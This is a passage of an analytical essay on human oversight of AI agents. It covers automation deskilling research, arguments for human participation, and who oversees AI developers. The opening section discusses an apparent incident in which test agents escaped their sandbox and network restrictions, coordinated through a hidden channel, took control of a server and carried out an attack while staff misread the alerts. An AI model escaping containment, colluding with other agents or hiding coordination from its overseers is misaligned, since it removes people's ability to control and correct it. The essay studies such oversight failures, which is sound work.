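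### Did outside control fail, or was it missing?

One reading of the incident is that outside control failed. OpenAI had a sandbox, network restrictions, security alerts and people on call with the authority to stop a test. The agents got past the sandbox and the network restrictions, and the people misjudged the alerts. On this reading, the incident is evidence that humans can't control a large group of capable agents from outside, even when the humans own the computers.

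The other reading is that outside control of the group was never properly in place. OpenAI ran the tests as thousands of separate jobs, left its chain-of-thought monitors off and had no rule about what to do if the agents began to talk to each other. This reading suits OpenAI because it implies that its existing tools would have worked if switched on. But it is a weak defence, because the models had probed their surroundings and communicated more and more during training, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described as "not that hidden" in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*.

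The first reading fits the period up to 7 July better. Staff had found the channel, linked it to the test and learned that someone had taken control of the server. They had enough information and authority to keep the agents switched off until they understood what was happening, but they restarted the tests. The second reading fits the days of the attack. From 8 July until Hugging Face's announcement, nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there knew the agents were working together again, so nobody was in a position to control them.

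The incident is weak evidence about what attentive people could do from outside, because for most of it no one was paying attention to the group. It is stronger evidence that access to records isn't enough. Someone also has to expect that agents might form a group, and decide in advance how to respond if that happens.

The July agents were also easier to catch than the purchasing firm's agents would be. They wrote openly about the channel in their reasoning, so a monitor reading one transcript at a time could have found the group. In the steel scramble, the same monitor would find nothing wrong in any single agent's log.

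## Do people lose their grasp of a system when they stop taking part in it?

In July 2026 OpenAI's staff could read the agents' records and stop the tests, but they misjudged most of the signs they saw. They had expected the agents to work alone, which may fully explain the mistakes. A more worrying possibility is that people who watch a system instead of working in it gradually stop understanding it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from the same month, gives the current version of this objection, arguing that people gain and keep the competence to oversee a task by doing it, and AI systems now do it instead. As the systems improve, people hand over more of the work, so better AI can weaken human oversight.

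Suppose the purchasing manager negotiated steel contracts herself for ten years before the firm installed its 50 agents. Now that she only supervises, her attention may wander within the hour, and her bargaining skill may fade over months. She may also lose her mental model, meaning her working knowledge of how orders, prices and suppliers affect one another, which she needs to notice that something is wrong. A break restores attention and practice can restore a skill, but a mental model can go out of date without her realising it, because the agents and the market keep changing.

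### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic case that automation undermines the people who supervise it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her main argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which is mostly monitoring the process and taking over when it goes wrong.
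2. Taking over requires practical skill and knowledge of the process, and people keep these only by using them.
3. Automation removes the everyday occasions for using them.
4. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which demands more skill than normal running.
5. Automation therefore leaves operators with the hardest cases and takes away the practice that would prepare them.

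Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring a plant may have become inexperienced again. An experienced operator changes the plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, and it moves smoothly to the new level. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth around the target. During a fault, an operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

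Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Monitoring does little to keep people prepared. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

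Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose a steel mill is slowly failing and the purchasing agents respond by moving orders to other mills. The price the firm pays stays steady, so the manager sees nothing unusual until the other mills have no capacity left. A buyer who called the mill every week might have heard about the trouble much earlier. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes of this kind and fail obviously.

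Better agents would also give the manager less practice. If the firm makes 1,000 deals a day and one in 1,000 needs her help, she handles one case a day. If the rate falls to one in 100,000, she handles two or three a year. The firm is better off, but she is less prepared for each case. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

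She even called monitoring "an impossible task" where a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, since the person then has no basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. This is too strong as a general claim. The manager can't redo 1,000 negotiations, but she can compare the firm's steel bill with what other buyers paid and with what arrived at the warehouse. She needs to understand the business well enough to choose those comparisons, but she doesn't need to be a better negotiator than her agents.

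### Situation awareness when automation fails

Bainbridge drew on scattered studies and industrial experience, and didn't measure how much competence a supervisor loses. The engineer Mica Endsley gave researchers a way to measure part of that loss. She divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. In the steel scramble, the manager perceives the problem if she sees that orders have risen. She understands it if she realises that her own agents are causing the price rise they are reacting to. She reaches the third level if she also expects the price to keep climbing until some of them stop.

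Seeing a reading without understanding it can be dangerous. An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, and according to slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. The number on the display could have looked right to someone who had forgotten which mode the autopilot was in.

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people solve navigation problems with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the program failed, people who had relied on more automation tended to take longer to decide for themselves and had lower situation awareness. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as people working by hand, but had understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had passively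 received answers instead of actively working them out.

A later experiment with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), complicates this account. People recovered worse from failures if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them, but their situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation, perhaps because they had more time to look around. Someone can therefore understand what a system is doing and still be slow to take it over.

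In 2014 a team from Germany and the United States combined 18 experiments, including these two, that compared degrees of automation. They ranked automation as higher if the machine did more of a given job, or if it chose and carried out actions as well as gathering and interpreting information. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a result always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no overall trend.

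| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload people report | 12 | −0.24 |

If we ignore ties, a tau of −0.34 means that recovery was worse in the more automated condition in about two out of three comparisons. This supports Bainbridge's argument, but the pattern has many exceptions. The result for situation awareness was barely statistically significant. Four of the 11 experiments found no effect on situation awareness, and two found that automation improved it.

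The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only interprets information with automation that also helps choose what to do. The average tau for recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and members of the same team ran both. This is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that the purchasing firm should let software point out a scramble and leave the manager to choose the response.

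The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. One of the other four used air traffic controllers and found that more automation made no significant difference on any measure. Critics also doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, whose behaviour they regard as emergent and essentially unpredictable. Short laboratory sessions can't show skills fading over months, so they are mainly evidence about attention and people's grasp of the situation at the time.

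### Endoscopists with and without AI

Medicine provides better evidence about skill, because hospitals record how often doctors find what they are looking for. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the change and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in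 about 39 more patients in the later group.

The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But AI isn't the only possible cause, because Poland had also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Including those examined with AI, the number of patients rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, also below the earlier rate. A change in patients would explain this, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI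 alone was responsible.

If the effect is real, lack of practice probably doesn't explain much of it. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did 648 examinations without it in the later period, not many fewer than before. A habit of waiting for the software's markers seems a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI help. Such a habit would be a failure of attention, which might be easier to correct than a lost skill.

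Replying to critics, they described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for better trials. One of them, Yuichi Mori, also worked on a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The table compares unaided detection in the two studies. The Norwegian trial counted patients with polyps at least 5 millimetres across instead of those with adenomas, so the changes in detection are more comparable than the levels.

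| Study | Doctors | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate changed significantly. The inexperienced doctors appeared to improve largely because the three with the lowest initial detection rates did very few of the later examinations. The results for the experienced doctors are reassuring but not conclusive, because the confidence interval includes a fall in their detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 percent.

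Another study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed doctors at a single centre for three years and analysed 4,712 examinations. Their unaided detection did not decline, but the centre had installed AI in only half its examination rooms, so they could keep practising without it. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

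A review of AI in bowel cancer prevention, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The two later studies make a large, general loss of skill seem less likely among doctors who still sometimes work without AI. They provide little evidence about people who never work without it, such as the purchasing manager, who no longer negotiates at all.

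Some losses may also be harmless. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguished the mistake of trusting wrong AI advice from a gradual shift of effort to other work. An endoscopist with AI might spend less time searching each image and more time checking that the camera has covered the whole bowel. They consider this shift safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. By the same reasoning, the manager can safely forget how to haggle over delivery charges if she can still recognise a scramble.

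The abilities needed to recognise trouble may fade sooner than practical skills. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of its automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more difficulty with mental work that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. How well they kept these abilities seemed to depend on how actively they followed the flight while the automation was flying. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that occasionally taking the controls is not enough to maintain a supervisor's mental model of the system.

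### People who never learn the job

The manager has ten years of experience, even if it fades, but her successor may never have negotiated a contract. Bainbridge saw the same problem in the automated plants of her day, which relied on skills that former manual operators had and later generations would not.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available on request, then without it again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. But people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask, so this doesn't prove that the help caused the poorer results.

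Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reduced that problem by assigning people at random in a trial published in January 2026. It asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the ability a supervisor of coding agents needs most. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that could have been due to chance.

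Some participants who used AI still learned well, especially those who asked it to explain ideas instead of having it do all the work. They chose their own way of using it, so their better scores may partly reflect greater interest or ability. The quiz also came right after a short task, and the people without AI might have forgotten much of what they learned within a month.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. It inferred AI use from patterns in their practice. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill for most users, but not for those on the rosters of two elite competitions. A likely reason is that these competitions select people who use AI alongside their own practice instead of as a replacement for it. Because the study didn't observe AI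 use directly, it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than Anthropic's trial.

Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI even if only one of them could do it alone. A successor at the purchasing firm could therefore appear to supervise the agents well for years without understanding them, because nothing has required her to. To find out whether she understands them, the firm would have to test her on a problem she can't solve by relying on the agents and their usual reports.

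### Displays, practice and air traffic control

Better displays could make up for some of the lost understanding. A count of bidders would reveal the steel scramble even to someone who had never bought steel. The 2014 analysis found no evidence that display design affected how well people coped with failures, but it had too few experiments to detect a modest effect.

Bainbridge pointed out that a good display designed for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones, and that one that makes everything easy to take in may teach people less about how the process works. For instance, a count of bidders won't show that the agents are also competing for lorries to deliver the steel. The manager would have to suspect this herself, and a simple screen gives her little reason to.

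Regular practice is the other remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator. van de Sande and colleagues propose periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and the World Economic Forum article recommends something similar for office workers. Bainbridge thought a crude simulator was enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that training fast reactions required an accurate one. Because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, she recommended teaching general strategies, partly by giving trainees problems that the trainer knows about but they do not.

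What the manager practises matters as much as how often she does it. Negotiating a few contracts by hand every week would maintain her bargaining skills, but it wouldn't teach her how 12 agents behave when they all try to buy the same steel. To learn that, she could run copies of the agents against simulated suppliers, have a colleague secretly change one of the rules, and try to identify the change. Such rehearsals should be much cheaper with software than with a chemical plant. However, she would learn the wrong lessons if the simulated suppliers reacted differently from real ones.

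Air traffic control shows that people don't have to do the work they supervise. Controllers keep aircraft safely apart without flying them, and most have never been airline pilots. But they do take part, by telling pilots when to climb, turn or wait, and they soon see whether an instruction has worked. In Baum and Laux's terms, a controller is often a gate, because an aircraft under their control normally needs permission to change course or height.

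Controllers seem to notice less when those decisions are taken away from them. In a simulation that Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported in 2001, professional controllers were worse at detecting potential conflicts when they monitored aircraft that chose their own routes than when they directed the traffic themselves. They had the same kind of training and display in both cases. This suggests that people keep a better grasp of a system when they make decisions and see the results than when they only watch, even if they never do the work itself. The purchasing manager might get some of this benefit by deciding every morning which agents may bid for steel, but whether she should become a full participant is a further question.

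### Supervising groups of agents

Evidence about people who supervise language-model agents is newer and more limited. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus about 5 percent for new users.

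Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for reasons to intervene, rather than simply losing interest. But we can't tell from usage records whether they interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, and people who got poor results may have quit long before their 750th session. Most of the users also knew something about the software they were working on, so the study isn't a good guide to how someone without that knowledge would supervise an agent.

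In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that people rely less on monitoring. They start from the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's job into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long. Baum and colleagues therefore favour setting rules in advance, as Baum and Laux described, with rules that also specify when the agent must call for help. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. She can't review dozens of messages an hour without losing the benefit of the agent, but she can tell it which information is confidential and later check how it applied that rule.

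This would help with lapses of attention, because the supervisor no longer has to stare at a screen. Regular inspection could also improve her mental model if she predicts what she will find and then checks. But she still needs that model to write good rules. The purchasing manager has to predict how the whole group of 50 agents will respond to a rule. If she predicts wrongly, she may believe she is in control because the agents are following her rule, even while it makes the scramble worse.

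It is unclear how far these findings apply to large groups of agents. Most of the experiments concern one person and one automated process. One of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis involved several unmanned aircraft and found no loss of situation awareness with more automation, but those aircraft weren't bidding against each other.

Supervisors of a multi-agent system may also have less understanding to lose than the objection assumes. In her ten years of buying steel, the manager never dealt with a dozen copies of the same program all reacting to a price rise within seconds. An agent taking part in that reaction doesn't understand it either if it sees only its own deals. Doing part of the work teaches someone about that part in detail, but not necessarily about the emergent behaviour of the whole. What the manager does learn about the group may become outdated when the firm replaces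 the model that runs it.

A fair test would randomly assign managers either to only monitor a group of agents or to make some of its decisions as well. After six months, the researchers would stage a kind of failure that none of the managers had seen, record who noticed it, and ask everyone to predict the effect of a new rule. If 80 percent of the managers who made decisions would notice the failure, compared with 50 percent of those who only monitored, the researchers would need about 39 managers of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Studying 78 people for half a year takes far more than a typical laboratory study, but a large company that already uses many groups of agents could probably run the test.

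## Would people govern better as participants?

Air traffic controllers seem to keep a better grasp of the traffic when they direct it than when they only watch it. The purchasing manager could go further and negotiate contracts alongside her 50 agents. Several writers recommend similar participation, for different reasons. Some cyberneticists and philosophers have argued that nobody can properly understand a system from outside it. Some recent writers on AI add that people who stop taking part in a system lose power over it as well as knowledge of it.

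### Observers as part of the system

In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, Heinz von Foerster (1979) distinguished first-order cybernetics, which studies observed systems such as a thermostat and the room it heats, from second-order cybernetics, which studies observing systems, including the person watching the thermostat. He rejected the scientific ideal that descriptions should exclude the observer's properties, because nobody could describe anything without properties such as senses and a language. When a man calls a painting obscene, for example, we learn more about him than about the painting.

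The manager's reports also depend on choices, such as whether to compare the agents' prices with last year's or with what rival firms paid. But most of the manager's checks only need to be as objective as a count of the steel in the warehouse, where a careful clerk and a careful auditor will both find 40 tonnes, whatever they think of the agents.

A better reason to treat the manager as part of the system is that her corrections change the behaviour she is correcting. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, who attended the conferences where cybernetics took shape, discussed this with the editor Stewart Brand in an interview, *For God's Sake, Margaret* (Brand, Bateson and Mead, 1976). Bateson said that cybernetics studies a whole circuit of causes and that "you are part of the bigger circuit".

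Suppose the manager cuts the agents' spending limit by a dollar for every dollar of steel they buy early. The agents come to expect this and bring forward another 80 cents of purchases for each dollar she cuts. An initial $100,000 of early buying then leads to $80,000 more, then $64,000, with each round smaller than the last. If they instead bring forward $1.20 for each dollar, the next rounds are $120,000 and $144,000, and the early buying keeps growing. A manager who studied only the agents would conclude that they were getting worse on their own. To avoid this mistake, she has to include her own decisions in her model of the system, but she can do that without negotiating any contracts.

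*Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1991) asks whether a person is apart from the universe or part of it. Von Foerster calls the question undecidable in principle, so he does not claim to have proved that people are participants. He concludes that each person has to choose an answer and take responsibility for it. He distrusted hierarchies because they let everyone claim to be following orders. The manager therefore has a good reason not to blame the agents for pursuing a target that she set, but that reason applies equally if she supervises them from another building.

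Mead (1968) had already made a more practical proposal in her own *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. She asked a new society of cyberneticists to examine itself as a system, including how many members it needed and whether it should plan to close after ten years. The suggestion received little attention, by the American Society for Cybernetics's own account. The purchasing firm could still adopt it by giving its supervision arrangements an end date. The directors would then have to check that the manager still understood the agents before renewing the arrangements.

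### Knowing the rules of a practice

The philosopher Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that people's actions get their meaning from rules, so an observer who doesn't know the rules can't say what the people are doing. Someone reading the agents' messages might notice that negotiations usually end soon after one side writes "best and final offer". To understand the phrase, the reader must know that it is meant to close the bargaining, and that a supplier who then lowers the price was bluffing. Winch thought understanding a society is more like how an engineer understands her colleagues than how she understands a machine.

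Software agents blur that contrast because they are machines that make offers, promises and complaints. As with a human buyer, the manager needs to know what an offer commits the firm to. She also needs to know what makes a language model likely to send one.

Winch did not require observers to take part, and he allowed them to use concepts that the participants lack, provided these depend on concepts the participants have. One of his examples is liquidity preference, an economist's term for the wish to hold wealth as cash. Business people may never use the term, but an economist can't apply it without understanding money, cost and risk. "Scramble" is similar, because an agent can order steel without the concept, but nobody can recognise a scramble without knowing what orders and prices are. Winch's argument therefore supports having a manager who knows the trade well, whether or not she still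 practises it.

### Conductors and team-mates

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon compared a person among machines to the conductor of an orchestra, rejecting the comparison to an overseer of slaves. A conductor can lead the players because she understands the music as they do. She sets the tempo but also responds to what she hears, and through her the players influence one another. Simondon thought people could have this relationship only with open machines, whose behaviour is partly undetermined so that they can respond to outside information. According to Daechsel (2021), in *Simondon's Technical Culture and a Politics of Problems*, he also considered education about technology as essential as literacy for taking part in society.

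Simondon's comparison to a conductor suits the purchasing firm in one respect, because a conductor listens to the whole orchestra while a violinist mostly hears the players nearby. But a conductor plays no notes, and many orchestras could get through a familiar piece without one, so by Baum and Laux's test the conductor is often a switch outside the work. The comparison therefore supports a manager who directs the whole group and knows its work, but it gives her no reason to negotiate contracts herself. It also assumes that events happen slowly enough for her to follow, and nobody can direct agents by hand when they react to one another within seconds.

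Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, make a more direct case for participation. They argue that control should come from people and AI agents working as a team, rather than from people supervising machines. Like Bainbridge, they think supervisors lose track of a system they rarely engage with, and they add that organisations make this worse. When an operator who has lost track responds badly to a failure, the organisation decides that operators are unreliable and automates more of the job, leaving the operator with even less to do.

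Their alternative has four requirements. People and agents need a shared picture of the task and of one another's limits. They need ways to tell each other what they are about to do and what has changed. They must be able to commit to an action when others are relying on it, and they need conventions built up by working together. Under this scheme, each steel agent would have announced its plan to buy early and then waited for an agreed time. A dozen announcements would have revealed the scramble before it began, but a program could have counted them as well as a human team-mate could.

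The evidence for teams is thin. Tsamados and colleagues rely on a review of 76 experiments, most of them conducted in laboratories with simulations and games. Most such studies are also short, and research on teaming has concentrated on how well the team performs rather than how well people control the machines. The argument also assumes that people stay involved because AI systems need frequent prompting and correction, but the purchasing agents run their cycles without prompting. So the criticism of supervision is more convincing than the claim that teams would do better.

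### What people can withhold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to participate that is unrelated to understanding. People influence economies and states openly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these systems need their work, taxes and military service. A government that depends on soldiers can't mistreat them too badly, since they might refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it.

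Rentier states illustrate how citizens can lose influence over their government. These states live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to the public. If AI did most of the work, other governments could come to rely on taxing the profits from AI in the same way.

Something similar can happen inside a firm. Before the purchasing firm installed its agents, 20 human buyers could have refused to deal with a supplier that used forced labour, and the directors would have had to take them seriously. One manager has much less leverage, however well she understands steel. She has it only over the directors, because the agents don't depend on her goodwill, and only while the firm would suffer without her. If the directors keep her signature on the contracts as a formality, they can stop requiring it whenever they like.

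In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens people's loss of influence. People also notice what is happening, organise and fight back, which could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that AI could help governments suppress protest.

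We can't settle the dispute from history, because people who opposed earlier technologies could still strike or refuse to fight, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken those powers. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. Its example suggests that people may keep their influence after a system stops needing them if they have already secured it in law. In the purchasing firm, that might mean giving the manager a formal right to halt the agents before the directors stop depending on her.

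### The case against joining in

The most obvious objection to participation is that people are slow. The manager had under 29 seconds to approve each of the day's 1,000 contracts, and negotiating them would take far longer. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence, but they still expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that don't.

A participant also sees only part of what is happening. Bateson and Mead, who both considered themselves part of the systems they studied, argued about this in their interview with Brand. Bateson disliked filming from a tripod because he wanted to move to wherever something important was happening, such as a man scratching his back. Mead replied that he would then miss the same man kicking the cat under the table. She said other researchers had found things in her and Bateson's long films of life in Bali only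 because the camera had stayed in one place. Bateson answered that any camera records about 1 percent of what happens, so someone has to choose the right 1 percent.

Both had a point that applies to the agents. A complete record of the firm's orders lets someone find a scramble afterwards, but only a person who knows the business is likely to look for one. A buyer negotiating a single steel purchase would see the price rising and might well buy early, as the agents did.

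The agents may also influence the people who work with them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams whose human members no longer steer the work by their own values. It warns that if such teams outcompete people working alone, more and more important work could drift away from what people want, but it does not show this happening. Tsamados and colleagues expect experienced teams to be less prone to excessive trust because their members know what to expect of one another, but they have no long-term evidence for this. A team's conventions can also come from outside it, since a committed minority can change what a whole group of agents does. A manager who learned to work by those conventions might adopt a supplier's idea without knowing it.

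People are poor judges of their own decisions. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students divide research money between two parts of a company. When the part they had chosen to fund did badly, they gave it more money in the next round than students who had not made the first choice did. A manager who has negotiated a contract with a steel mill may also be slow to admit that the mill is failing.

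### Fluency without doing the work

These objections would matter less if the manager could understand the work without doing it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think people often can. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do a job, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of the people who do it. People gain interactional expertise by spending a long time talking with those workers.

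Collins tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for about 30 years without doing their research. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field in writing, and nine other researchers tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven of the nine were unsure, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

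The test was small and measured only how well Collins could discuss physics. He might still have been unable to find a fault in a detector. But a manager's work is largely asking good questions and judging the answers, and Collins could evidently do much of that. The manager could learn the same way from steel buyers, suppliers and the engineers who maintain the agents. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, add that people get better at oversight by taking part in it, which is plausible, though they offer no data.

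However, acquiring interactional expertise requires talking to experts. Once agents do all the buying, the firm's human buyers will leave or forget what they knew. The manager could question the agents instead, but agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, and their fluency about steel doesn't prove that they understand it. Collins and Evans therefore give a good reason why the overseer need not take part in the buying herself, but some other person probably must.

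### Three mixed arrangements for the 50 agents

The firm could keep some human participation by having software pick ten of the 1,000 daily deals at random for the manager to negotiate herself. At 20 minutes each, they would take more than three hours of her day. Negotiating them would maintain her bargaining skill and keep her in direct contact with suppliers, who can tell her things the agents' record omits. Random selection would also let her compare her results fairly with the agents' results.

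Medicine provides some indirect support for this, since endoscopists who still did some examinations without AI kept their skill in two of the three studies discussed earlier. But a random sample would almost never show her a scramble. If 12 of the day's 1,000 deals were part of one, the chance that her ten would include at least two of them would be about 0.6 percent. She might learn more if the software picked one material each day and gave her ten purchases of it, leaving the rest to the agents. She would then be buying in the same market as the agents and could notice if they were pushing up the price. The fair comparison would be harder, though, because her purchases and theirs would affect each other.

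The firm could instead rotate its staff, with each person spending three months buying and the next three overseeing the agents. Airlines do something similar with check pilots, who assess other pilots and usually keep flying ordinary routes themselves. Rotation gives overseers recent experience of the work and some distance from it, provided nobody reviews contracts they negotiated. But the firm has to train everyone for two jobs, and a problem that develops slowly may go unnoticed when overseers change.

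The best evidence for rotation comes from a laboratory experiment published in 2004, in which the economist Klaus Abbink found less bribery when the people playing officials met a different partner each round than when they kept the same one. This makes it plausible that rotation would help stop agents or suppliers from winning over an overseer, but it doesn't show that overseers who rotate understand a group of agents any better. Rotation also works only if the firm still has some buying for people to do.

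A small human-run unit would provide that work. If three people kept buying a few of the firm's materials without the agents, the manager would have practitioners to talk to, her successor would have somewhere to learn the trade, and the firm could check the agents' prices against those its own people paid.

The unit would also make the manager's right to stop the agents much more useful, because the firm could do without them for a while. Suppose a day without any purchasing costs the firm $500,000, and the manager sees signs of trouble that have a one in ten chance of coming from a fault that costs $2 million a day. The expected loss from letting the agents continue is $200,000 a day, so stopping them would cost more than it saves. If the unit can place the most urgent orders and reduce the cost of a day's stoppage to $100,000, stopping becomes the better choice.

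If the unit costs $300,000 a year and the firm spends $100 million on materials, the unit adds 0.3 percent to the bill. The directors will see that cost every year, but they may go years without seeing the benefit. Kulveit and colleagues suggest subsidising human participation in important parts of the economy, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have a reason to get around any measure that costs them money. The firm's buyers might quietly start using AI to keep up, and people would then run the unit in name only.

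There is little direct evidence that such a unit would work. The United States Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, partly for fear that an attack could disable satellite navigation. The decision shows that a large organisation thought a backup skill was worth teaching, but not that the skill would be good enough in an emergency. The purchasing firm could test its unit by switching off its agents for one planned day every few months and recording which orders the unit failed to place.

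## Who oversees the people and companies that oversee the agents?

The purchasing firm's directors decide whether the manager keeps her human buyers and her right to stop the agents. Shareholders and accountants check the directors, but they can't tell whether the language model behind the 50 agents is safe to rely on. The company that developed the model is better placed to know, but someone has to check that company too. The regress of oversight therefore continues outside the firm, from the developer to any evaluators it lets in, then to regulators and courts, and finally to the public.

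| Overseer | What they can see | Whom they depend on | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Her agents' orders and logs, and the warehouse count | The directors | Spending limits, pauses and new instructions |
| AI developer | How its models behave in training, tests and use | Investors and customers | Changes to a model, or its withdrawal |
| Outside evaluator | What the developer agrees to show | The developer for access, and donors or clients for money | Nothing, though it can publish criticism |
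| Regulator | What the law allows it to demand | Legislators, and companies for most of its information | Fines, orders and bans |
| Court | Evidence from the parties to a case | Someone who brings the case | Damages and injunctions |
| Public | What the others publish | Journalists, evaluators and companies | Election results and lost sales |

The people who know most about a developer's models often have the least power over the developer. An evaluator may read thousands of internal documents but be unable to stop a test. A court can order a company to stop, but usually only after harm has occurred.

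### When a company judges itself

AI developers write their own safety rules, test their own models against them and decide whether the results are good enough. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that this isn't governance, because governing, like refereeing, requires two parties. A football team that officiates its own match has no referee, however fair its players are.

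Part of the complaint is that when a model judges its own conduct, the faults behind that conduct may also affect its judgement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, assesses Claude models and includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Sawaf accepts that self-evaluation can work if the judge's failures are independent of the system's, but thinks an AI system that judges its own behaviour never meets that condition.

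The rest of the complaint is that the people who would have to delay a profitable model work for the company that profits from it, and that company can change its own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but a promise that a company can withdraw whenever it chooses gives outsiders little protection.

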